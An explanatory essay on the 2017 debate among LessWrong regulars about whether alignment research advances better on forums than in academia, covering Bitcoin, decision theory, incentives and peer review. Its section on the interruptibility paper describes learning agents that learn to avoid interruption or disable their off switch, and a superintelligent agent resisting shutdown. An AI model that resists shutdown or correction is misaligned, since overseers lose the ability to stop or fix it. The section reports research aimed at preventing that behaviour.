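# Whether alignment research progresses better on forums than in academia: the 2017 debate

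## What was the 2017 debate, and which cases set it off?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than people, pursue what their designers or users intend. Much of the early writing on it appeared on LessWrong, a public discussion forum that opened in 2009. In 2017, several of the forum's regulars argued on Facebook about whether academia could make the key intellectual progress that alignment needs. By academia they meant universities and the systems around them, such as journals, peer review and grants. Ben Pace, who was helping to launch a rebuilt LessWrong at the time, edited the conversation into a post titled "Intellectual Progress Inside and Outside Academia".

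The question mattered partly because Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work (called OpenPhil in the debate and renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), had begun paying academics to work on alignment. Some participants doubted that this would produce anything useful.

Five people did most of the talking, and only Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, held a university post. Wei Dai, who opened the discussion, was an independent researcher. The *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* covers his writing from the Cypherpunks mailing list in 1994 to LessWrong from 2009. Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studied the theory of alignment, and Rob Bensinger worked there. Vladimir Slepnev had worked on MIRI's mathematical problems and had since mostly moved away from them. Qiaochu Yuan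 and Maxim Kesin added a few short remarks.

Pace copied only the comments whose writers gave permission. He left out the threads of people who asked him to keep their replies private, so a reader cannot tell how much disagreement is missing from the post. None of the comments he included are by an academic decision theorist or a professor of machine learning.

Two other texts belong to the same argument. The earliest is a series of comments under *The reality of emergence*, a LessWrong post on an unrelated subject. Wei Dai quotes from these comments in the Facebook thread. The other text is Wei Dai's post *Online discussion is better than pre-publication peer review*, which mostly reprints a comment he had made in an earlier discussion. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading LessWrong, dates Pace's compilation to 2 September 2017 and Wei Dai's post to 5 September.

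### The first exchange

The comments turned to academia when somebody listed "betting against academia" among Yudkowsky's biggest mistakes. Another comment added that MIRI published very few peer-reviewed papers per researcher. Slepnev thought everything would have gone better if the whole effort had been in academia from the beginning, with more work, discussion and credibility.

Wei Dai answered that academia "can be terribly inefficient", and gave two cases. Academics had written hundreds of papers on electronic cash before Bitcoin, but none led to a commercial success or proposed anything close to Bitcoin's design. They had also written dozens of papers on the absent-minded driver, a puzzle in decision theory, and made little progress. Meanwhile, people on LessWrong had produced Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT) and Dai's own updateless decision theory (UDT), two theories of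 rational choice that Dai considered a clear advance. Since very smart people go into academia, he suspected that its incentives were the problem.

Slepnev replied that, by the same argument, something must be wrong with incentives outside academia, since nobody there had come up with the absent-minded driver problem, and most of the prerequisites for both Bitcoin and UDT were academic work.

Wei Dai conceded that academia would obviously have more total results, because few people outside universities have the resources to do research. He wanted to compare results per unit of work or cost instead. He argued that the few outsiders who worked on digital cash "quickly converged" on ideas like Bitcoin, while many academics spent more years on it and never did. He excluded problems that can be solved through steady technical improvement, such as making ciphers a little stronger each year.

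Slepnev then suggested that academia might be unable to take particular steps within each field, which outsiders have to take, but able to do the work before and after them. The later debate took up this idea. Slepnev thought that in decision theory academia had laid the groundwork and got stuck, LessWrong had taken a key step, and progress had then stalled because the result never fed back into academia. Wei Dai disputed that progress had stalled, but came to think that "missing steps" described the problem better than "failing fields". He concluded, more pessimistically, that an institution that cannot take a step may also be unable to notice that the step is missing, or to recognise it when somebody else takes it.

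On Facebook, Slepnev changed the name to "newcomer steps" because he believed that people inside academia had often changed its direction. Wei Dai objected that every field gets newcomers each year as PhD students, yet in his two cases the steps came only from people who stayed outside academia. If such steps depend on fresh eyes, alignment researchers should join universities and bring their ideas along, but if they depend on independence, researchers who join could lose the ability to take them. Wei Dai had raised that danger in the first exchange, and he put the question to Yudkowsky, who blamed academia's incentives.

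### Digital cash

Anyone can copy a digital coin, so digital cash needs a way to stop people from spending the same coin twice. The academic schemes that followed David Chaum's work in the 1980s relied on a central server run by something like a bank, but banks showed little interest. In 2008 someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto proposed Bitcoin, in which the users keep the record of payments themselves. Wei Dai wrote that he couldn't think of anything Bitcoin uses from the academic papers on digital money, and that its designer had to go back to "basic cryptographic primitives".

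Bitcoin's parts can be traced to their sources fairly precisely. Its ledger is a chain of time-stamped blocks, each tied to the one before. Nakamoto took this structure, with few changes, from papers that Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta wrote in the 1990s, and cited them. Haber and Stornetta had wanted a digital notary for documents such as patents and contracts. Within each block, a Merkle tree lets a user prove with little computation that a given payment is in the record. Ralph Merkle proposed it in 1980 for directories of digital certificates. Proof of work requires a computer to solve a puzzle that takes effort but whose answer is easy to check. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor introduced the idea in 1992 to deter spam by making it take more computation to send. Adam Back reinvented it in 1997 under the name hashcash. He is hard to classify as inside or outside academia, because he was then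 both a postdoctoral researcher and one of the cypherpunks, activists who hoped to change society through cryptography.

Other parts of Bitcoin have a looser connection to earlier research. Its ledger identifies users only by public keys, an idea from Chaum's 1981 paper on untraceable email that he applied to payments in 1985. Bitcoin also counts computing power instead of members, as James Aspnes and colleagues suggested in 2005, so that nobody can outvote the rest by inventing thousands of fake participants. Computer scientists had studied since the early 1980s how separate machines can agree on a record when some of them fail or send false information, but Nakamoto did not cite that literature and solved the problem differently.

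Wei Dai's claim therefore holds if read narrowly. Most of the academic parts came from research on notaries, spam and distributed computing, and the field that studied digital money contributed little. Chaum's keys are the main exception, though much of the later work on digital cash had moved away from them. Dai's wider conclusion is much weaker, because chained timestamps and proof of work are specific products of 1990s academic research, well beyond basic primitives. Slepnev was right about the prerequisites.

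Nakamoto's own contribution was to make the parts support one another. Computers race to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block of payments and receives new coins. If the block contains an invalid payment, the other computers reject it and the winner loses the reward. The reward is worth having only if the currency has value, which requires a secure ledger, which in turn requires enough people competing for the reward. Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* that the achievement was combining "decades-old pieces", not inventing new mathematics.

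The outsiders were not especially quick either. Wei Dai published b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin, in 1998. Neither b-money nor Nick Szabo's similar proposal, bit gold, had a secure way to settle disagreements over the ledger, and ten years passed before Nakamoto supplied one. Academics then largely ignored Bitcoin for several years, and many argued informally that it could not work even though it was already running. That supports Wei Dai's point about recognition. But *Bitcoin Is Worse Is Better* also describes almost uniformly negative early reactions from friendly cryptographers and digital currency enthusiasts, whom one would expect to recognize its value first.

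### Decision theory

The decision theory case starts from Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of a player. One is clear and holds $1,000. The other is opaque, and the predictor has already put $1,000,000 in it if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both.

| Player's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
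|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory (CDT), which Wei Dai took to be the academic state of the art, the player compares what each act would cause. The money is already in place, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 either way, and the player takes both. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the player compares what each act would be evidence for. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box get $990,000 on average and people who take both get $11,000, so the player takes one.

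Under UDT the player chooses a policy, a rule that fixes what to do after each possible observation, instead of a single act, and judges it as if they had not yet observed anything. The predictor's forecast depends on that policy, so a policy of taking one box brings the million. UDT differs from EDT when both boxes are transparent. A follower of EDT or CDT who can see the million takes both boxes, while a follower of UDT still takes one, because people with that policy are the ones who tend to find a million.

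The absent-minded driver problem is another example of the same reasoning. A driver should leave the motorway at the second exit, but cannot tell the exits apart or remember having passed one. In the usual version, leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4 and missing both is worth 1. A plan to drive on at each exit with probability *p* has an average value of 4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*², which is highest at *p* = 2/3. On reaching an exit, the driver may reason that it could already be the second one and that it would be better to turn off more often than planned, but a driver who follows UDT keeps to the plan.

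Wei Dai's own experience gave him reason to think that academia had misled people. Before he read Yudkowsky's posts, he had assumed that the academic consensus on Newcomb's problem was correct, and had built a more complicated version of UDT so that it would take both boxes. In a comment under his post on peer review, he wrote that UDT would probably not exist without forums, which gave him motivation and feedback.

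It is unclear whether academia had rejected these ideas. Slepnev asked whether anyone had ever submitted TDT for peer review, and Wei Dai did not know. Another commenter under *The reality of emergence* recalled that MIRI had tried to hire an academic to get TDT through review and that "it didn't work out". Nothing in the exchange shows that anyone ever submitted it to a journal. Wei Dai replied that academics can recognise a result without a journal's approval, and that getting a paper accepted takes a great deal of effort for little extra attention. This is reasonable, but if nobody submitted TDT, its history is poor evidence of how reviewers would have judged it.

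Better evidence would come from *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), presented at an academic workshop in May 2017, months before the Facebook debate. Nate Soares was MIRI's executive director and Benjamin Levinstein a university philosopher. The paper sets out functional decision theory (FDT), a successor to TDT and UDT. Under FDT, an agent picks the output of its decision procedure that does best wherever that procedure runs, including inside a predictor. The *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper three years later, as Levinstein and Soares (2020). In the workshop abstract, EDT and CDT face "fatal counterexamples", but the journal version drops the word "fatal".

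Yudkowsky and Soares argued for their theory in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) without an academic co-author, and the editors of a philosophy journal rejected the paper after one round of revision. Wolfgang Schwarz, a referee who had recommended another round, explained why in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He agreed that the paper made a significant point, and wrote that his own disbelief was no reason to reject it. He objected that the paper was unclear, placed itself badly in the existing literature and did not support its main claims with coherent arguments.

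One of his objections concerns a central part of the theory. To compare two acts, a follower of FDT must suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Under ordinary logic, anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, so the agent needs some special way to work out what would be true in that case. Yudkowsky and Soares offered none, and had themselves identified this as the main open question.

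Schwarz also questioned whether followers of FDT do better. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people demands $1 to keep a ruinous secret. Under FDT, the victim refuses, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz called this advice "insane" for someone who is already being blackmailed. He allowed that an engineer who wanted an agent to prosper over its whole life might judge it differently, but even then the answer depends on the agent's environment, since someone could set out to punish followers of FDT.

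The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) made a similar point on LessWrong in *A critique of functional decision theory*. He argued that an agent who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the best one, a principle he named Guaranteed Payoffs, and that FDT violates it. A MIRI employee replied with a hypothetical bet. A predictor offers a fair coin toss on which you win two dollars or lose one, but it pays winners only if it predicts that they would have paid after losing. Under Guaranteed Payoffs, you would keep your dollar after losing, so you could never collect a win and would give up a bet worth 50 cents on average. The two sides disagree about whether to judge the choice when it is made or the rule beforehand, and neither can settle that by comparing how much money the agents make. A later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory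 as commitment*, describes the debate as at an impasse.

FDT has since received a little attention in journals. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) lists it among the theories that agree with EDT on Newcomb's problem, though Levinstein is hardly neutral about FDT's standing. A defender of CDT has also written a paper that grants FDT's intuitions for the sake of argument. This is more attention than Wei Dai found in 2017, when he looked up citations and saw no academics building on MIRI's ideas, but it is far from acceptance.

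### What two success stories can show

Wei Dai chose both cases because outsiders had succeeded in them, and he had worked on both himself. He therefore knew them unusually well, but they are a poor sample. He was careful not to claim too much from them, and on Facebook he credited academia with complexity theory, public-key cryptography and zero-knowledge proofs. Nobody in the exchange listed outsiders who had tried and failed. Comparing results per unit of work requires counting the hours and the failures on both sides, and nobody gave figures for either. It also requires deciding which side's total should include the academic research that Nakamoto used.

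The single case of Bitcoin is enough to refute the belief that a large academic field will find any valuable idea whose parts are already available. But one case cannot show how often fields miss such ideas, or whether outsiders would usually do better.

Bitcoin's critics could watch it run, which is not yet possible with UDT. Its supporters and the academic critics disagree about whether UDT is a step forward, so counting it as a step that academia missed assumes that the supporters are right. Alignment research in 2017 was in much the same position, because the systems that most worried researchers did not exist and no one could test a proposal on them.

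## Why might universities fail to do alignment research?

Yudkowsky thought academia's bad incentives were obvious and were enough to explain why it missed steps that outsiders took. Most of the others offered a different explanation or wanted a more detailed one.

### Yudkowsky's argument from incentives

University researchers advance by publishing in major journals and winning grants, which are proxies for the knowledge universities exist to produce. Yudkowsky thought very little in this system rewards real progress. He cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it, and principal-agent problems, in which employees pursue their own interests instead of their employer's.

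A researcher who ignored academia's rewards and worked only on the real problem would have a miserable career and fall behind the people competing full-time for space in the major journals. Colleagues would then have little reason to pay attention to the work. Yudkowsky had watched Open Philanthropy sponsor academics to work on alignment, and thought that they could not produce real work.

Wei Dai asked why academia can take some steps and not others. Yudkowsky thought that only success needs explaining, because most institutions in history have never solved a hard intellectual problem. He compared asking why academia had not produced updateless decision theory to asking why JC Penney, a chain of department stores, had not. In his account, FBI agents get ahead by closing famous murder cases, and psychologists by submitting papers with impressive statistics that later fail to replicate. He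 thought that the psychologists who do repeat famous experiments to check them are doing science in addition to what their profession rewards.

The comparison with the department store JC Penney is weak. Unlike JC Penney, philosophy departments employ decision theorists, so it is more surprising when philosophers miss something in decision theory.

Yudkowsky gave a fuller version in his book *Inadequate Equilibria* (November 2017). In its simplest model, a project needs both a researcher and a grantmaker. Researchers want citations and grantmakers want prestige. If only the researchers had the wrong aims, a single altruistic researcher could take a project that would do enormous good but bring few citations to a willing grantmaker. But if grantmakers are chasing prestige as well, that researcher can't get funding, and an altruistic grantmaker can't find a qualified researcher. Everyone is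 already competing as hard as they can for citations or prestige, so nobody has time or money to spare.

Under this model, an outsider can spot something a whole field has missed and still be unable to win grants or fame with it. Yudkowsky's example was his wife's winter depression, which the standard lightbox had not cured. He found no study that had tried much more light, so he hung more than a hundred LED bulbs around their apartment. This seemed to mostly work, but he had only one patient and no comparison group.

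The model gives a less pessimistic prediction for alignment than Yudkowsky's. Open Philanthropy wanted to fund neglected work for the good it might do. It needs only a few researchers willing to give up citations, and tenured professors can do that without risking their jobs. Yudkowsky's argument therefore also has to assume that the funder cannot tell real alignment work from imitations. He believed this, but the only paper he named as an example was one Armstrong had co-written.

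One reader on LessWrong noticed that Yudkowsky introduces the prestige motive as an assumption for a toy example and later treats it as established. Yudkowsky warned in the same chapter that arguments of this kind are easy to invent against almost any institution.

### Academia's successes

Wei Dai objected that academia has produced many deep results, and that a theory of its failures also has to account for them. His examples included complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems need, and public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. He also listed zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

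His other two examples were theories of rational choice. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if they were maximising the average of a quantity called utility. Leonard Savage extended this in the 1950s to cases where nobody supplies the probabilities. These two examples count most against Yudkowsky because they are conceptual advances in the same subject as UDT.

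Qiaochu Yuan pointed out that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had invented public-key cryptography first. Wei Dai answered that academics reinvented it independently about four years later, with far fewer resources. GCHQ kept its work secret until 1997, so the academics could not have copied it. The example therefore still holds despite Yuan's correction. GCHQ's invention is also a second problem for Yudkowsky, because GCHQ is a large government bureaucracy, the kind of organisation he said does not do science.

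Yuan also doubted that "academia" was a useful category, since it grouped von Neumann with everyone else. Armstrong thought that academics were often productive but that it was hard to get them to work on the right problems. Wei Dai accepted this as a better way to put his question.

Slepnev asked Yudkowsky whether Scott Aaronson's research on quantum computing was an exception to his rule. Yudkowsky did not answer in the published threads, but Aaronson discussed his own field, theoretical computer science, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He thought it healthier than many fields because it has plenty of well-defined problems, and even a complete outsider gets credit for solving one. Entry costs almost nothing, since the work needs no expensive equipment.

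Yet Aaronson also asked why his field had not invented Bitcoin or quantum computing, despite laying some of the foundations for both. He wondered whether it overvalued difficult mathematics relative to simple, revolutionary ideas. Some of his colleagues had founded a conference to correct this, but the conference came to look much like the rest of the field. That supports Yudkowsky's view that good intentions do not change what a field rewards. However, quantum computing came largely from physicists, who were outside computer science but in many cases worked at universities.

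Aaronson liked the book but doubted that its main mechanism explains most failures. In about two-thirds of his own fights with bureaucracies, he traced the problem to a single person who could have solved it without losing anything but chose not to. Those fights were not specifically about research, but if the same is true of research, some of academia's failures are easier to fix than Yudkowsky's model implies.

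### Were researchers better in the 1940s?

Yudkowsky explained the successes by saying that a few colleges in a few countries had once been in an unusual state that let them solve hard problems, and that this had ended. He thought things might be different with the researchers and incentives of the 1940s. In the book, he wrote that after the Second World War, research money briefly grew faster than universities could train new scientists, so scientists could follow ideas they liked until competition for funding returned.

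The dates of Wei Dai's examples do not fit this explanation well. Von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage belong to the right period, but academics developed public-key cryptography in the 1970s and zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. Yudkowsky said only that things had got much worse "in recent decades", so he could place the decline later, but then the post-war boom would no longer explain it.

Bensinger doubted that researchers in the 1940s were much better suited to alignment. Many of the best minds of the early twentieth century worked on quantum mechanics and made great progress by ordinary scientific methods, but he thought they handled its philosophical questions carelessly. He estimated that physicists took about 50 years to go from finding Schrödinger's cat strange to allowing that large objects might really be in two states at once. Physicists still dispute that interpretation, so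 the example will persuade only people who already share his view of it.

He made a similar point about nuclear weapons. He saw no better forecasting or strategy in the 1930s than he would expect today. One possible exception was that physicists nearly managed to keep their results secret, but a smaller field and the threat of war may have made that easier.

Bensinger's last argument concerned AI. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good both knew enough to begin thinking about alignment, and a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College showed that a fair number of researchers took the prospect of real AI somewhat seriously. If that generation had been far better at such questions, Bensinger would have expected at least a hint that one of them had thought about alignment for more than two hours. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, did give such a hint in 1960, when he warned that people had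 better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. But no research field grew out of his warning, so Bensinger's comparison mostly stands.

### Other explanations

Bensinger suggested that people have always been bad at conceptual questions, and that the standard methods of science do not help much. Earlier researchers solved the easier problems, and AI happens to depend on the kind that remain. He said that before about 1880, people explored strange ideas freely but did not insist on precision. For the next century scientists demanded precise, testable claims, which brought rapid progress but made them slow to explore anything they could not obviously test. Later a few groups learned to combine free exploration with precision, and he named parts of analytic philosophy, the Extropians mailing list and Philip Tetlock's work in psychology as examples. Since most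 of these examples are academic, his account gives more weight to method than to being outside a university.

Wei Dai thought that mailing lists and blogs had let people reach slightly harder problems, but that progress this way depends on enough hobbyists with the right interests finding one another, which is rare.

Armstrong blamed specialisation and a lack of urgency, citing his own attempts to publish. He had worked on anthropics, the study of what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers, and argued in a paper that decisions should replace the probabilities its specialists debated. Those specialists were not ready to be told to ignore their main debate, and philosophers who studied how probability relates to decisions were not interested in anthropics. Armstrong suspected that people found the paper interesting but irrelevant to their own questions, and they had no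 sense that some questions were far more important than theirs. He admitted that he had not been willing to put the paper into their language.

Slepnev thought the outsiders had communicated badly. He had asked why Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher specialising in anthropics, was not more excited about UDT. Armstrong had presented it to Bostrom a few times and felt that Bostrom never fully understood it. But Yudkowsky himself doubted that decision theory could do away with anthropic probability, and thought Bostrom might have felt the same. Bostrom's lukewarm response is therefore poor evidence that academics cannot recognise a good idea.

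Wei Dai objected that many LessWrong readers had understood UDT without much trouble. Slepnev replied that most of them had met the subject through a very persuasive post by Yudkowsky, and that academics had not yet accepted that framing. He said academics would be "uniquely good" at developing the idea if they accepted it, so he thought it clearly wrong to refuse the one-time effort of persuading them. Maxim Kesin thought this would take too much effort from people who could do useful work elsewhere, and suggested persuading a few eminent academics instead.

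Wolfgang Schwarz's later objections to the functional decision theory paper partly support Slepnev, because better writing would have answered some of them but not all.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, commented under Pace's compilation (as Vanessa Kowalski) that the debate lumped all disciplines together. She saw no decline in mathematics or physics but thought much less of academic philosophy, so she was not surprised that UDT was slow to catch on there. Computer scientists, she wrote, mostly choose problems because they are interesting, and few do so because the problems are important to the world. To attract them, she thought, alignment researchers would need a critical mass of impressive mathematical results, and UDT still lacked a solid mathematical foundation. She expected academics to join in after one person or a small group took the first risk. Her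 account agrees with Aaronson's description of a field in which anyone can get credit for solving a well-defined problem.

The explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Bad incentives (Yudkowsky) | Money for academics produces publishable papers and little real progress | Academics make important advances in alignment while pursuing ordinary careers |
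| Conceptual questions are hard for everyone (Bensinger) | Forums and earlier generations struggle too | Some group or period solves such problems reliably |
| Specialisation and lack of urgency (Armstrong) | Academics take up a problem once it fits their field or seems urgent | They still ignore it when both are true |
| Poor communication (Slepnev) | Better explanations win academics over | Academics understand the ideas well and still reject them |
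| Disciplines differ (Kosoy) | Computer scientists join once there are appealing mathematical results | Strong results appear and attract nobody |

None of the published comments mention the cost of computing, which became an obstacle later. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that training a leading model in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which university departments cannot match.

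### The interruptibility paper

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Armstrong and Laurent Orseau, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was the only piece of alignment research that the participants discussed in detail. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The paper is about how people can interrupt such an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

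"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. The designers want it to go out because carrying is more important. But it rains half the time, and then an operator has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. These interruptions make outdoor work less rewarding than sorting, so the robot learns to stay inside. Another agent might learn to disable its off switch.

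Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour rather than an event in its surroundings. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually acts in the way that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

Whether this happens depends on how the agent learns. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent moves its estimate of an action's value towards

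reward received + *γ* × value of the best next action,

where *γ* is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An override changes what the agent does next, but not which next action would be best, so the estimate still comes out right in the end. Sarsa, another standard method, uses the value of the action that the agent really takes next. If an operator forces that action, the interruption affects the estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes so if the agent updates its estimate with an action that it would have chosen itself.

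These proofs assume that the agent can get from any situation to any other, so no mistake is irreversible. They also require the override to fail sometimes, at a rate that shrinks towards zero, because an agent that people always stop at the same point could never learn what lies beyond it. Another theorem drops the first assumption, but it covers an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

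Yudkowsky considered the paper a big step down from Armstrong's other work on corrigibility, an agent's tendency to help people correct it and not resist. He said that Armstrong had needed to dumb it down for a mainstream journal, and he counted fancy equations as a form of dumbing down. He also claimed that publication had stripped out all the caveats and any mention that the work was incomplete, which later researchers need to know.

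Taken literally, Yudkowsky's complaint is wrong. *Safely interruptible agents* (2016) appeared in the proceedings of a peer-reviewed conference, as Oxford University's record of the paper shows, and it does have caveats. Orseau and Armstrong wrote that it was unclear whether all learning algorithms could be made safe so easily, and that interruptions the agent knows about in advance might need "a completely different solution". They also mentioned the concern that a superintelligent agent might resist shutdown. The complaint is fairer if Yudkowsky meant that the paper does not explain how small a part of corrigibility it covers. Even so, he had called the paper "groundbreaking" in *Interruptibility*, a wiki page he last edited in February 2017.

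The paper is also an odd test of universities, because its first author worked for a company and Armstrong listed MIRI as well as Oxford among his affiliations. At most it shows what researchers give up to publish in a mainstream venue.

Armstrong defended the paper he had written with Orseau, though he called the mathematics "fun but ultimately pointless" and agreed that the paper said little about AI safety. Writing it had taught him how to model such problems in terms that machine learning researchers like, and he said he could now design ways to make practically any agent indifferent to a given event. He had also wanted researchers to accept part of the problem and part of the solution, so that later papers could present harder versions as a known problem with one more assumption.

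Bensinger accepted this reasoning but worried that if the most visible alignment papers routinely obscured why they matter, many researchers could learn the wrong lessons in the years before a franker statement appeared. He was more concerned about papers that overstate their importance than about ones that understate it. MIRI had tried two remedies. One was to publish a short paper without the full safety rationale and put a longer version that included it online. The other was to explain a result's significance candidly in the blog post announcing it.

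MIRI had already applied the second remedy to this paper. Its announcement, *new paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility, and explained that corrigibility is meant to keep a very capable system from defending its goals when its designers have given it the wrong ones. That supplied much of the context that Yudkowsky found missing, but only for people who read MIRI's blog.

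Other researchers did take up the problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments for learning agents, includes one in which an agent can press a button to prevent interruptions, and a safe agent leaves the button alone. Orseau co-wrote it, so this work was not entirely independent. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong when it calls for standard ways to stop AI agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists interruptibility among its principles for agents and advises developers to build shutdown mechanisms that work outside the agent's own reasoning.

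Armstrong's hope that the problem would become familiar has therefore largely come true. The solution he developed with Orseau has had less influence on these two recent documents. The documents mainly recommend controls that people impose from outside, whereas he and Orseau studied how to keep an agent from learning to resist such controls.

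## Does open online discussion judge research better than peer review?

In peer review, a journal or conference asks a few experts to assess a paper before accepting it. Some people had told Wei Dai that academia needs this system despite its flaws, because cranks and people repeating refuted ideas would otherwise take up too much of researchers' time. Wei Dai thought that a forum like LessWrong filtered research better, and that cranks and old ideas were easy to recognise there.

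### Wei Dai's filter

Wei Dai based his argument on how he read LessWrong. He judged posts in his own speciality himself and commented on the interesting ones, and he used votes and comments to decide which other posts deserved attention. He saw two advantages over peer review. Specialists can see all the unfiltered work in their field, so only one of them has to notice promising work and tell the rest. Comments are also public, so people who criticise carelessly damage their own reputations.

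An example with invented numbers shows how much the first advantage could matter. Suppose thirty people read a paper and judge it independently. Each has a 10% chance of endorsing it if it is good and a 5% chance if it is bad. Three peer reviewers have the same chances of endorsing it, and a journal accepts the paper if at least two of them do.

| Rule | Chance that a good paper passes | Chance that a bad paper passes |
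|---|---|---|
| At least one of 30 readers endorses it | 96% | 79% |
| At least three of 30 readers endorse it | 59% | 19% |
| At least two of three reviewers endorse it | 3% | 0.7% |

At least one of the thirty readers endorses almost every good paper, but most bad papers also get an endorsement, so a single one is weak evidence of quality. Requiring three endorsements works much better. If 100 out of 1,000 papers are good, about 59 good papers and 169 bad ones get at least three endorsements, while the journal accepts about three good papers and seven bad ones. The proportion of good papers is similar in both groups, but the journal misses nearly all the good papers.

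The example may underrate the reviewers, who have agreed to read the paper closely and could be better at judging it than a passing reader. If each of them recognised a good paper half the time, the journal would accept half of the good papers.

It also assumes that the thirty readers judge independently. If they all had the same training and reached the same verdict, they would do no better than one reader, and the 96% would fall to 10%. LessWrong's readers were far from independent. Slepnev had pointed out that most of them learned decision theory from the same post by Yudkowsky, and Wei Dai's habit of checking votes first means early votes influence later ones.

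Peer reviewers also influence one another, though usually only after writing their first reviews. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) cites a study of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in which disagreement between reviewers fell by 9–10% after authors replied to the reviews.

If someone on a forum praises a bad paper, another reader can point out the error in a later comment. But comments do not help a good paper that everyone passed over, because nobody is discussing it.

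One commenter disputed that cranks are easy to deal with. Dealing with them took so much effort, the commenter wrote, that academics had given up trying, and the commenter had done the same on LessWrong. Wei Dai agreed that it might be too much for someone who also had an academic job, and suggested reading only posts that already had many votes or praise from trusted people. That would save time, but if most specialists did it, few would be left to find promising work that has no votes yet.

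### How consistent are peer reviewers?

The best evidence on peer review comes from NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, which has twice sent some of its papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014, using about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, and described it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). The committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process, or about 26%. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted, although with so few acceptances the true figure could plausibly be between about 40% and 60%.

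The second experiment, in 2021, gave almost the same result with five times as many papers. In *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the committees had accepted the same share of papers by lottery, they would have disagreed on about 35%. Counting borderline decisions as agreement lowers the observed disagreement from 23% to 16%.

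The committees were least consistent about the best papers. One picked 29 of the 882 for special presentations and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. They agreed much more often on what to reject, and only about 15% of the papers rejected by one committee were accepted by the other.

Repeating such experiments is expensive, so Huang used the public review scores of about 36,000 papers submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2025 to estimate how often two committees would have disagreed. The estimate was roughly 20–25% of papers, with no clear change over the nine years. The method slightly underestimates disagreement when checked against the 2021 experiment.

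Consistent decisions can still be wrong, so Cortes and Lawrence also looked at what happened to the 2014 papers over the next seven years. Among accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with later citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was weak, at 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They concluded the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

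Citations are an imperfect measure, especially for Yudkowsky, who thought academics chase them instead of real progress. Still, these results fit Wei Dai's view that a small panel often misses valuable work, but they do not test his more serious worry that a whole field may be unable to recognise a missing step. Both committees came from the same field, so they would share its blind spots and both reject an idea the field could not understand.

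Cortes and Lawrence also argued that some inconsistency can be good, because if reviewers are going to make mistakes, it is better for the mistakes to vary than for every committee to reject the same kind of paper. At least 427 of the rejected papers later appeared in other venues, so rejection often delays publication rather than preventing it.

Wei Dai had much weaker evidence for forums. He said that LessWrong's system worked reasonably well in practice, but neither he nor anyone who replied to him cited a test of its votes against the judgement of independent experts. Such a test would also require a standard for good research, which is hard to agree on even among co-authors. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey, co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better roughly a third of the time.

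A doctoral student later complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the alignment community ignored important work. The student had published a proof, at a leading conference on AI theory, that a certain kind of agent would not try to kill everyone if one of its parameters was high enough. But the student's post about it on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research linked to LessWrong, got only 22 upvotes and one comment. The most upvoted reply to the complaint disputed the student's account of the result, so the low score could have been a mistake or a fair verdict.

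### Would anyone review papers voluntarily?

In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (2021), the philosophers Heesen and Bright argue for abolishing pre-publication review throughout science. Researchers would post papers online when they thought them ready and update them in response to comments. Journals would then choose the best papers already online, and could use reviewers to select them. Parts of mathematics and physics already work much like this, since researchers there treat posting a paper online as publishing it.

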